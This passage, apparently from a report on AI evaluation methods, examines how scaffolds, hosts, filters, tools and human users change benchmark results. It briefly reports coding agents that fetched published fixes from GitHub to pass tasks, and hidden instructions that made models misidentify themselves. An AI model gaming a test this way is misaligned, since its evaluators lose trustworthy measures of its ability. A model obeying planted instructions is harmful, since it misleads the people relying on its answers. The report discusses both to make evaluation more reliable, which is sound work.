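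*Agent Evaluation Reliability* analysed a larger set of results from the same leaderboard. It estimated how reliably each benchmark ranks models or whole systems, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for whole systems. For models, it ranged from 0.148, on Online Mind2Web, to 0.841. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and adding tasks can't average out the effect of using so few. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the Online Mind2Web figure only to 0.153. Having so few scaffolds also makes the estimates uncertain. For example, the estimate of how similarly two scaffolds rank models on Online Mind2Web is 0.151, with a plausible range from 0.004 to 0.577.

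Scaffolds seem to matter less in coding. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports results for three models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of model explained 2.7% of the variation in whether individual attempts succeeded, and the choice of scaffold explained 0.3%. Both figures are small because a single attempt depends heavily on the task and on luck, but their nine-to-one ratio is within the range that Bulut found. Bulut also estimated the ability of 25 models on Terminal-Bench without results from its standard scaffold, and those estimates correlated at 0.95 with the models' results in that scaffold. One model in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Inkling, still scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two.

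The best evidence on how much results vary by chance comes from Liu and Han, who ran seven models in three coding scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and then repeated runs without changing anything. They blocked internet access after finding that the agent had fetched the published fix from GitHub in 71% of early trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Across many pairs of runs on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a median of 13% of tasks had a different outcome when the set-up stayed the same. The median was also 13% when the scaffold changed, and no scaffold was consistently best. It was 26% when the model changed.

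There were exceptions. With the open model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds on a larger set of 445 tasks. The likely cause is that OpenCode doesn't ask the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit. This ended 34 trials, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks, so a scaffold chosen from the Qwen results might be a poor choice for DeepSeek.

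Without repeated runs, chance differences can easily be mistaken for effects of the scaffold. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) compared three models with similar leaderboard scores in three scaffolds on 100 coding tasks. When the scaffold changed, the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons. This is only weak evidence that the scaffolds caused the reversals, because about half of the comparisons would reverse anyway if the models were equally good and their scores differed only by chance.

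Scaffolds can differ much more in cost than in accuracy. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites two Terminal-Bench results for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 57.8% in one scaffold using 3.9 million input tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) and 52.1% in another using 256.9 million. In Liu and Han's tests on the 45 hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest with GLM-5.3-Flash, without a detectable gain in accuracy, but only 8% more with Claude Opus 5.5. A buyer therefore needs to measure cost, too, with the model they plan to use.

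### Whether stronger models shrink the differences

Epoch AI reports that scaffolds have a larger effect on weaker models. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Liu and Han's results only partly fit this one. The gaps below are the percentage-point differences between each model's best and worst scaffolds.

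| Model | Pass rates on the larger set | Gap on the larger set | Gap on the 45 hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 67–72% | 4.7 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 70–79% | 9.2 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81–84% | 1.8 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93–95% | 2.0 | 4 |

The strongest model has small gaps on both sets, but DeepSeek, the second strongest, has the largest gap on the hard tasks. Gaps may also shrink on the larger set partly because a model that passes 95% of tasks has little room to improve. Opus 5.5 failed 4.9% of tasks in its best scaffold and 6.9% in its worst, or about 40% more. Qwen3.8 failed 20.7% and 29.9%, also an increase of a little over 40%. The difference for Opus is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Still, a team that repairs every failure by hand would care more about the 40% increase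 than the 2-point difference.

Weaker models may depend more on the scaffold because they get stuck more often, and much of a scaffold's value may lie in preventing unfinished work. Wang and colleagues tested open models of modest size and attributed about a quarter of the variation in scores to the scaffold and its interaction with the model. On questions about long patient histories, Gemma 4 scored 0.49 in one scaffold and 0.77 in another. The scaffolds usually differed more in how often the agent produced any answer than in how well it did on questions answered in every scaffold.

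Improvements in scaffolds still matter for current comparisons. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, models' scores rose significantly after the group upgraded its scaffold in February 2026. The page's default chart now leaves out the older results. Mixing results from the two versions would have made the newer models look like a bigger advance than they were.

Stronger models may even widen the differences in behaviour that depends on instructions, since a model that follows instructions closely will also follow bad ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded far more to the checking prompt than GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did, and changing the scaffold markedly lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score in Gringras's sycophancy test.

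## How outside suppliers change what is being tested

An experiment that changes only the software around a model requires the model itself to stay the same. Researchers can make sure of this if they download the model's weights and run them on their own computers, but if they rent the model from a host, they have only its name to go by. AI Ping, a Chinese service that routes requests to different hosts, listed 29 hosts in late 2025, 24 of which offered at least one model from the developer DeepSeek. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that these hosts mostly charged close to the official price for popular models but differed much more in speed, in how much text they accepted and in how they reported errors. Several of these researchers work for AI Ping, which benefits when hosts differ, but other groups have also found large differences.

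A product may also depend on a cloud company's content filters, a search index, tools that another firm runs, or instructions from the firm that built the product. Any of these can change a test result even when the model's weights stay the same.

### What a host can change

A host has to choose a numerical precision. Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers. Rounding them to 8 bits, a form of quantization, halves the memory they need and usually makes the model cheaper to run. The rounding slightly changes the probability of each possible next token. That seldom matters in a short answer, but in a long calculation one different token near the start can change the result.

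*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. An endpoint is the address at which a host offers one version of a model. Thirteen endpoints used 16-bit weights, and the other six used 8-bit weights or belonged to faster product lines with names like "Turbo". On average, those six scored 5.5 points lower on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and 9 points lower on the 2025 questions from AIME, a school competition. Quick tests of general knowledge showed no gap. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so 9 points is fewer than three questions. The faster products may also differ in more than their precision. The programmer Simon Willison has observed that even knowing a host's precision may not be enough to predict how well its version will perform.

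Formatting errors can do more damage than rounding. A model receives a conversation as one long text, with special markers to show where each turn begins. The developer supplies a chat template for assembling this text, and the host's software has to apply it correctly. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes a case in which vLLM, an open-source program for running models, applied the template incorrectly. An engineer used vLLM to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and sent it 4,000 test requests. The model produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on the same test when Moonshot's own service ran it.

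The engineer found three faults:

- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often carried on the text instead of answering it. As a security precaution, vLLM drops any template setting that the model's files don't explicitly declare, and the files had not declared this one.
- vLLM converted empty messages into a small data structure, which the template then pasted into the prompt as if someone had typed it.
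- The parser, the code that finds tool calls in the model's output, expected labels such as "functions.search:2". When the model wrote "search:2", the parser threw the whole call away. The model was more likely to write the short form if earlier messages came from another system that used it.

After repairs, 1,007 of 1,325 tool calls were valid. In some of the remaining failures, the model called a tool that the request had not offered. Moonshot's service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which limits the model's output to the tools offered. The service also corrects the labels in earlier messages. Moonshot's perfect record is therefore partly due to software outside the model.

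Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* compares other hosts with the company's own service on 4,000 requests. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025 for the September version of Kimi K2:

| Host | Tool calls | Share in valid form | Agreement with Moonshot on when to call a tool (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | Reference |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | At least 80% |
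| Together | 1,266 | 72% | At least 80% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% |

The F1 score here treats Moonshot's decision to call a tool as the correct one. Even repeated runs on Moonshot's own service matched only 84% of the time on average, because the model's output varies by chance. Groq's calls were all valid but often came at different points from Moonshot's. Together's timing was acceptable, but more than a quarter of its calls were malformed. A host's results with one model may not hold for another. With Kimi K2 Thinking, DeepInfra's share of valid calls was 87% and Together's was 85%. Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, so its choice of test deserves some suspicion, but the faults in vLLM show how such large differences can arise.

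Limits on length can make a service unusable for some tasks. A host may offer a shorter context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) than the model supports. A platform that wants to include long threads with its posts then has to shorten the threads or find another host. Hosts also limit the length of answers. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to take GPQA Diamond properly, but some hosts allow fewer. Others cut answers short before the advertised limit or rejected requests because too many had arrived. When Epoch AI used Amazon's service through the router OpenRouter, the setting for how much the model should reason did not get through, so the model performed the same at all three levels.

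Epoch AI concluded that the host is the largest source of variation in how evaluators access a model, especially an open one. Hosts did noticeably worse with GLM-4.6, which was new at the time, than with the more established Qwen3. Scores are therefore least reliable in a model's first weeks, when many buyers look for them.

Some hosts report failures as successes. Li and colleagues recorded empty replies that carried the standard code for success. If a platform's software hides a post only when the reply contains the word "violation", it will leave the post up when the reply is empty. A benchmark script might count an empty reply as a wrong answer or exclude it.

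### Checking whether two endpoints serve the same model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned the question of what a host is running into a statistical test. It needs only the text of the answers, and it works like this:

1. The auditor chooses some prompts and fixes the settings, such as temperature and maximum length. In one version, the prompts were 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens.
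2. The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model and from the host. Ten per prompt gives 250 from each.
3. The auditor compares pairs of answers to the same prompt, position by position, and counts the matches. Let *a* be the average number of matches between two trusted answers, *b* the average between two of the host's answers, and *c* the average between one of each.
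4. The distance between the samples is D = *a* + *b* − 2*c*. If both endpoints serve the same model, the three averages should be about equal and D should be close to zero.
5. The auditor mixes all the answers together, deals them at random into two groups of the original size and calculates D again. The p-value is the share of many such shuffles in which D is at least as large as it was for the real groups.

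Suppose *a* and *b* are both 12 and *c* is 9, so D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If 8 of 1,000 shuffles give a D of 6 or more, the p-value is 0.008. An auditor who had set the threshold at 0.01 would conclude that the two endpoints behave differently.

In the summer of 2024, Gao, Liang and Guestrin applied a version of this test to 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at nine companies. They failed an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of the published weights, and 11 failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the published weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Percy Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and adds that no host knew about the results before publication. Hosts have changed a great deal since 2024, so the method is now more useful than the list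 of failures.

A low p-value means the answers differ, but not necessarily that they are worse. For example, hosts sometimes add a watermark, a statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. On a set of coding problems, D explained only 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between two endpoints. A platform that gets a low p-value still has to check whether the difference affects its own task.

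A high p-value also doesn't prove that the models are the same. In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test detected changes such as rounding and watermarking a median of 77% of the time. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) got much worse results in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* when they tried to detect 8-bit rounding in smaller models. The test flagged it less than 20% of the time and usually close to 5%, which is the false alarm rate for a test with a threshold of 0.05. For larger models, the test became weaker when a host sent only some requests to a substitute.

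A dishonest host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the genuine model. Auditors can make this harder by using fresh prompts that resemble ordinary traffic, such as recent posts from the platform. They learn little by asking the model its name, because Cai and colleagues could often get models from other companies to identify themselves as Llama by adding a hidden instruction.

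More sensitive tests need more access. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that checks how highly a local copy of the model ranks the host's answers by probability. The paper's own method relies on a shared random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. With the same seed, an honest host should give almost exactly the same answer as the local copy. But some hosts don't let customers set the seed, and only the developer of a closed model has a local copy to compare with.

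Unofficial resellers of closed models are the most worrying case. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resold access to models in places where the developers do not offer it. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 endpoints at three of the services with a fingerprinting tool, which identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions, and 11 failed. On MedQA, the test of medical knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service and about 37% through each of the three resellers. Fingerprinting is probabilistic and can't establish what a reseller intended. The failure rate is also weak evidence about established hosts, which don't hide where their models come from. But some published scores probably belong to models other than the ones named in the papers.

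### Updates without notice

A supplier can change the weights, filters or hidden instructions behind an endpoint and keep the same name, so an endpoint that passed the equality test in March may be different in June. Auditors can look for such changes by repeating the test with last month's answers as the trusted sample.

In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system to track changes in how language models moderate content. They collected 3,121 pieces of text from Wikipedia on 421 social issues and repeatedly asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to copy them. They also ran the texts through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a classifier that other companies can build into their products. Because the models only had to copy neutral text, a refusal probably had more to do with the subject than with the difficulty or tone of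 the request.

Overall refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across models. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more texts about Israel, and in early September GPT-5 began refusing texts about medication abortion. OpenAI had announced neither change. Texas legislators passed a bill on abortion pills around the time of the second change, but Dai and colleagues had no evidence that one led to the other. They also couldn't tell from outside which part of OpenAI's service had changed.

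Changes like these can be hard to see in an overall refusal rate. If a model began refusing to repeat five texts on one topic, its refusal rate across all 3,121 texts would rise by only 0.16 percentage points. A platform that relies on such a model to handle posts about abortion would need to monitor that topic separately. Updates can also improve a service. Li and colleagues found that several models were faster to answer in the last week of the study than in their first week on a host.

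### Cloud filters and the Oversight Board's study

Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models as well as their own, and both offer content filters that run alongside the model. A customer who sees a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or a filter. Testers therefore need to record which filters were on.

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) is a good example. The Board is an independent body that rules on Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 it sent ten models requests about leaders and governments in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The Board made each request five times and received 13,524 responses. The models refused these shares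 of the requests:

| Request | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Write a critical protest flyer or satirical limerick | 14% | 34% |
| Give a yes-or-no political opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justify violence or write satire about it | 94% | 92% |

The gap between 14% and 34% applies only to the flyers and limericks. The Board estimated that the odds of refusal for these were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, but the plausible range is wide, from 2.8 to 27, partly because the sample had only ten places. The law can't be the whole explanation, because Taiwan protects political speech and still had the fifth-highest refusal rate.

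The Board reached the three OpenAI and xAI models through Microsoft's Azure and the other seven through Google's Vertex AI, and it turned off both companies' additional filters. Comparing countries is reasonable because each model answered questions about all ten places through the same host. Comparing models is less reliable because the Board did not test any model through both hosts, so a difference between a model on Azure and one on Vertex AI might partly be due to the hosts.

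The study was run with the filters off, so it gives good evidence about the models but less about products built on them. A company that leaves the filters on may see more refusals, and the increase might differ between Thailand and Chile. The Board warns that a model's tendency to refuse could spread to every product that uses it, the same concern raised by the dialect fault shared by 200 platforms. But a product might also get past a refusal by giving the model more context or sending the request to another model. The Board did not set out to test how people experience finished products.

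### Outside data, tools and instructions

When a product searches a database that another company maintains, the product's answers can change whenever that company updates the data. A moderation system might correctly label a post about an election unsupported in the evening, then wrongly give it the same label the next morning because the database has not yet added the results. An evaluator who uses a saved copy of the database gets repeatable scores, but those scores apply only to the day the copy was made.

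Live web search creates another problem because many of the tests are on the web. Epoch AI warns that an agent may find the original dataset or a site that has copied some of the questions. Evaluators can block such sites, as Liu and Han did after their agents downloaded published fixes, but new copies keep appearing. Two scores may differ because one evaluator had a more complete list of sites to block.

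Singapore AISI includes among the risks for agents tools that return unexpected or malformed results or stop working altogether. It recommends that the test environment faithfully reproduce how a tool communicates. A moderation agent might ask an outside service whether a link is malicious, get a blank response because the service is overloaded, and conclude that the link is safe. A test with a simulated link checker that always gives a clear answer would not expose this fault.

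The instructions may also come from another company. A platform can buy a finished classifier, as Bluesky does from Hive, or a moderation product that combines a rented model with the seller's own prompt. The seller may keep its prompt secret and change it at any time. The checking instructions that greatly improved Claude's answers did not improve GPT-4o's, so a seller that changes the model but keeps the prompt could get different behaviour. The Oversight Board used a system prompt telling all its models to follow the user's instructions exactly. If a customer-service company told the same models to avoid politics, they would probably refuse far more flyers.

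### What this means for a model test

The host is part of S in the formula B = f(M, S, C), so a benchmark score from one host may be lower than the weights can achieve, and it may not apply to another host.

Even one company's service can give different results through different interfaces. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own interface and the standard one that most hosts support. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot AI traced many odd benchmark scores for Kimi K2 Thinking to wrong settings for how the model picks its tokens, and warned that users can't tell a weak model from a badly run one.

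Moonshot now publishes checks for hosts. They test whether the host applies the right settings and handles images and tool calls properly, and whether the model can still produce long mathematical answers, which tend to expose rounding errors and memory faults. The full set takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. That is practical for a host, but a small customer might prefer to run a few hundred of its own tasks on both the developer's service and the host it plans to use. If results from the two services differ no more than repeated runs on one service do, published scores are a reasonable starting point.

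How much an evaluator should worry about the host depends on what the test is for. A researcher who wants to compare models should try to remove the host's faults, ideally by running the weights locally. A platform that has already chosen a host should leave those faults in, because its users will encounter them. The developer's own service isn't always a suitable reference, because it may include extra software, as Moonshot's does, or offer weaker data protection than a customer needs.

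### What this means for a system test

A test of the whole product includes the host, the filters and the tools, so it doesn't rely on a score from one host applying to another. But it may not show why the product failed. The vLLM engineer found the template fault by assembling the prompt separately and sending the finished text to a lower-level interface. Most of the failures disappeared, which showed that vLLM's formatting was at fault. A customer of a closed moderation product can't do this because they have no access to the prompt or the intermediate steps.

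Changing versions make it even harder to assign blame. Suppose a platform's wrongful removals rise from 2% to 5% in a week when both its host and its link checker were updated. If both suppliers still offer their old versions, the platform can test all four combinations:

| | Old link checker | New link checker |
|---|---|---|
| Old host | 2% | 2% |
| New host | 2% | 5% |

In this invented case, each supplier can truthfully report that its update causes no harm with the other's old version. The fault appears only when the two updates run together, perhaps because the new link checker sends longer reports and the new host cuts them off. If either supplier has deleted its old version, the platform can't fill in the table. Error messages don't always help, because Li and colleagues found hosts that reported their own faults as mistakes by the customer.

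Evaluators must also choose between simulated and live tools. A simulated tool is cheap, gives the same response every time and can't harm anyone, but it fails only in the ways its designers thought of. A live tool shows how the real service behaves that day, but a second run may give a different result. It may also act on real accounts, which is why Singapore AISI advises isolating tests from live services. One compromise is to record a live tool's responses, including errors and delays, and replay them in most tests. A few live runs with dummy accounts can then show whether the recordings are out of date.

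### How many combinations to test

Suppose a platform is building a moderation agent. It can choose from four models, each available from three hosts. The link checker has five versions in circulation, and the agent uses four prompts for different kinds of post. That makes 4 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 240 configurations.

If a configuration fails with probability *p* on each run, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, that chance falls just below 5% after 299 runs, so 300 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Testing all 240 configurations this way takes 72,000 runs. If a person spends one minute checking each result, the checking takes 1,200 hours, or about seven months of full-time work.

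72,000 runs may not be enough. If a configuration fails once, the platform needs about 470 runs of it in total to support the same claim. And if all 240 configurations failed 1% of the time, about 12 would still complete 300 runs without a failure. To be 95% confident that every configuration fails less than 1% of the time, the platform would need 844 runs of each without a failure, or more than 200,000 runs altogether.

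There are several ways to test fewer:

| Plan | Configurations | Runs at 300 each | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover every pair of options at least once | 20 | 6,000 | Faults that need three particular parts |
| Start from one configuration and change one part at a time | 13 | 3,900 | Faults that need two changed parts |
| Test only the chosen model, host and link checker, with all four prompts | 4 | 1,200 | Faults in any other configuration |

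The smallest plan is defensible if the platform will use only those four configurations, can stop its suppliers from changing versions, and repeats the tests whenever it makes a change itself. Changing one part at a time is a reasonable way to narrow down the options when the parts barely affect each other. It would miss the fault in the table of hosts and link checkers, which appears only when the host and the link checker are both new. Covering every pair would catch it, but might miss a fault like Kimi's discarded tool calls, which required a particular model, a strict parser and a conversation history from another system.

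Spreading 300 runs at random over all 240 configurations takes much less testing, but it puts an upper bound only on the average failure rate. A configuration that failed every time would have a 29% chance of never being tested. The platform might accept that risk if the agent only queues posts for human review, but not if it can close accounts by itself.

None of these plans works if the 300 runs are too alike. Running one post 300 times mostly measures the model's randomness, so the platform needs 300 different posts that resemble its real traffic. It can also rerun the same posts every week to look for changes its suppliers haven't announced.

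## Experiments that add human users

In nearly all the tests described so far, the evaluator chose the model's input and scored its output. In a product, users decide what to type and what to do with the answer. A patient may not mention that a headache came on suddenly, a student may never open the tutor, and the author of a deleted post may not appeal. A trial with users therefore measures how often people end up with the right result, which can differ greatly from how often the model produces it.

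### The same task done three ways

The most informative design tests the model alone, people alone, and other people with the model's help on the same tasks. Suppose a platform tries this on 500 posts, and the model judges 88% of them correctly, moderators 80%, and moderators who can see the model's verdict 83%. If the platform plans to keep people in charge, it needs to know the 3-point gain from showing them the verdict, which a benchmark of the model alone would not measure. Moderators who saw the verdict would have done 5 points better by accepting it every time, so they must overrule the model wrongly more often than they correct it.

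Researchers have to decide what help people working "alone" may use. A tool looks more useful when the comparison is with people who have no help than with people who have a search engine, which most of them would otherwise use. Researchers also have to decide how to count people who receive the tool and ignore it. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a trial in which 101 physicians wrote management plans for medical cases, some with an AI assistant and some without. The trial used the same rubrics to grade the physicians' plans and the models' own. Its main analysis is by intention to treat, which means it groups every plan by the physician's assigned arm, whether or not the physician used the assistant. A second analysis counts only plans for which the physician used AI. This comes closer to measuring the effect of use, but it loses the benefit of random assignment, since physicians who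 choose to consult an assistant may differ from those who don't.

### Medical advice for the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues ran a large trial of this kind at Oxford, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each one or two of ten medical scenarios. One scenario described a 20-year-old student who gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

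Three groups of participants could chat with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, a model that searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Each group supplied 600 responses. The researchers also gave every scenario in full to each model 60 times, with no participant involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
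|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while chatting with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which works out to a little under half of cases.

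On average, the models named a relevant condition about 26 percentage points less often when chatting with a participant than when working alone. Participants' final answers included one at least 34 points less often than the chats did, so the larger drop came after the model had already mentioned a relevant condition. The models typically suggested two or three conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of their suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

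The ranking of the models also changed from one measure to the next. Command R+ did worst when tested alone and best in conversation, but its users then listed the fewest relevant conditions. The margins of error in the last two comparisons overlap, so the changes in ranking may be due to chance. Still, the scores from testing the models alone did not predict which model would serve users best.

To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information needed to identify the condition, and in 7 of those the participant mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. The models also made mistakes. In one conversation, the model gave part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Elsewhere in the data, two people described the symptoms of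 a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The large gap between 94.9% (the models' average) and 34.5% concerns naming conditions. What a patient does next matters more, and the models alone averaged only 56.3% on that measure. Llama 3's lead over its own users there could have been due to chance. With 600 responses per group, the trial could reliably detect a difference of about 8 percentage points, so it would probably have missed a 3- or 4-point improvement in people's decisions from using the chatbots. The participants were also paid £2.25 to play a role. People who are really ill have more reason to take care over what they type, though they may also be frightened or in pain.

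Scores on a medical benchmark would not have predicted the users' results well. The researchers selected 236 MedQA questions on the same medical conditions and compared each model's score with its users' success rate. The benchmark score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons, and in several cases the model scored above 80% while its users succeeded less than 20% of the time. Across scenarios, benchmark scores and user success rates were largely uncorrelated.

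All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far stronger. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether their users would too. A model that asks for missing symptoms could plausibly reduce the first loss. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) tested something similar in Google's health app, in a trial offered to 5,960 adults in the United States. Some participants used a chatbot with minimal instructions, and others used one of two agents that took them through set steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to each patient's health context than the chatbot's, and similarly safe. The agents' users also felt prepared more often. These results are encouraging about the questions a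 well-designed product can ask, but they provide little evidence about the second loss, because the trial had no group without AI and measured ratings and feelings, not whether people made the right decision.

### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

The Oxford researchers had to match benchmark questions to their scenarios after the fact, but Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) started from the benchmark in *ChatBench*. They took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, and recruited 650 online workers for the main study. Each worker answered three questions alone and nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The workers had to send the chatbot at least one message but could otherwise use it however they liked. They earned ten cents for each correct answer on top of a flat fee.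 Half of them, chosen at random, had to try each question alone before turning to the chatbot.

Chang and colleagues scored the models alone in two ways. In the usual format, the model receives the whole question and must reply with a single letter. Its accuracy in this format differed from that of people using it by an average of 21 points. When the model could answer in its own words, the difference fell to 10 points. Evaluators can thus make a model test much more realistic with almost no extra effort, although a 10-point difference is still large.

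The choice of model mattered less once people were involved. When the models answered without users, in their own words, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than Llama. When people used the models, the gap was 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 if they tried the question first. A company might reasonably pay for the better model to gain 25 points but choose the cheaper one if the gain were only 5.

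The gap narrowed for two reasons. First, people got wrong answers to some questions that GPT-4o answered correctly alone, mostly because they asked it a different question. Chang and colleagues examined conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though GPT-4o had answered the original question correctly in all 50 solo attempts. In 36% of these conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer but the user submitted something else. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the user had left out something essential, such as a number in a mathematics problem. Second, people got right answers to some questions that Llama got wrong alone, either by spotting its mistake or by asking in a way that led it to the right answer. On balance, the chatbots helped. Workers who tried a question first corrected 54% of their wrong answers with a chatbot's help and abandoned 10% of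 their right ones.

These figures are approximate because they depend on GPT-4o's labelling of the conversations. In these figures, most problems also occur at a different point than in the Oxford trial, where more went wrong after the model had given good advice. The tasks may explain this, since matching a clear answer to one of four lettered options is easier than judging which illness on a list of possibilities fits.

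### Simulated users

Since including people changes the results this much but takes time and money, a second language model might play their part. Some multi-turn conversation benchmarks already work this way. Both research teams tried it and compared the simulated users with the real ones.

In the Oxford version, one model read a scenario and posed as the patient while another gave advice. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did. Their choices were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 pairings of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. The scenarios that were hard to diagnose also differed between simulated patients and people.

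Chang and colleagues also trained a simulator of human users. They first gave GPT-4o a question and told it to act like a person seeking the answer from a chatbot. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the real conversations covering 60% of the questions and tested it on the other 40%. The figures below are correlations with real users' accuracy across questions, where 1 is perfect agreement.

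| Prediction based on | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone, in its own words | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| A simulated user without training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| A simulated user trained on real conversations | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Adding the untrained simulator made the test look more realistic, but it predicted real users' results less well than the model's solo answers did. Its main fault was making too few human mistakes. Training fixed part of this, but with Llama the trained simulator improved only slightly on the solo answers, from 0.61 to 0.65. The test also used the same two chatbots as the training conversations, so ChatBench does not establish that the simulator can predict how people will fare with a new model, which is the main reason an evaluator would want one.

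### Three trials of AI tutors

The medical and ChatBench participants worked on assigned tasks at a screen. Schools and universities add teachers, timetables and students who may not want to do the work. Three recent trials of AI tutors had very different results. They report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely students' scores are spread. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile.

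Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covered 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. Half of the classes used Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that mostly asks leading questions, in about half of their lessons for eight weeks. The teacher introduced each topic, pairs of students worked through it with Gemini, and the class then discussed it. Scores on a test that an outside firm wrote and administered rose by 0.258 standard deviations relative to the other classes, with a plausible range from 0.027 to 0.488. Students who were already strong in mathematics gained most. The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so the gain reflects the combination of Gemini, pair work and discussion, and the report treats the teachers' part as essential. Google was also testing its own product. Its announcement, Ghahramani's *Measuring the impact of learning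 with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (2026), equates the gain to 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. That figure is so large because the conversion implies that a typical year adds only 0.15 to 0.22 standard deviations.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two school years. In randomly chosen grades, students who were behind in mathematics spent their daily remedial sessions on Khan Academy, a practice website, with its AI tutor Khanmigo one click away. Students in the other grades had their usual remedial teaching, which often included practice software without an AI tutor. The programme raised scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year and cost about $15 per student.

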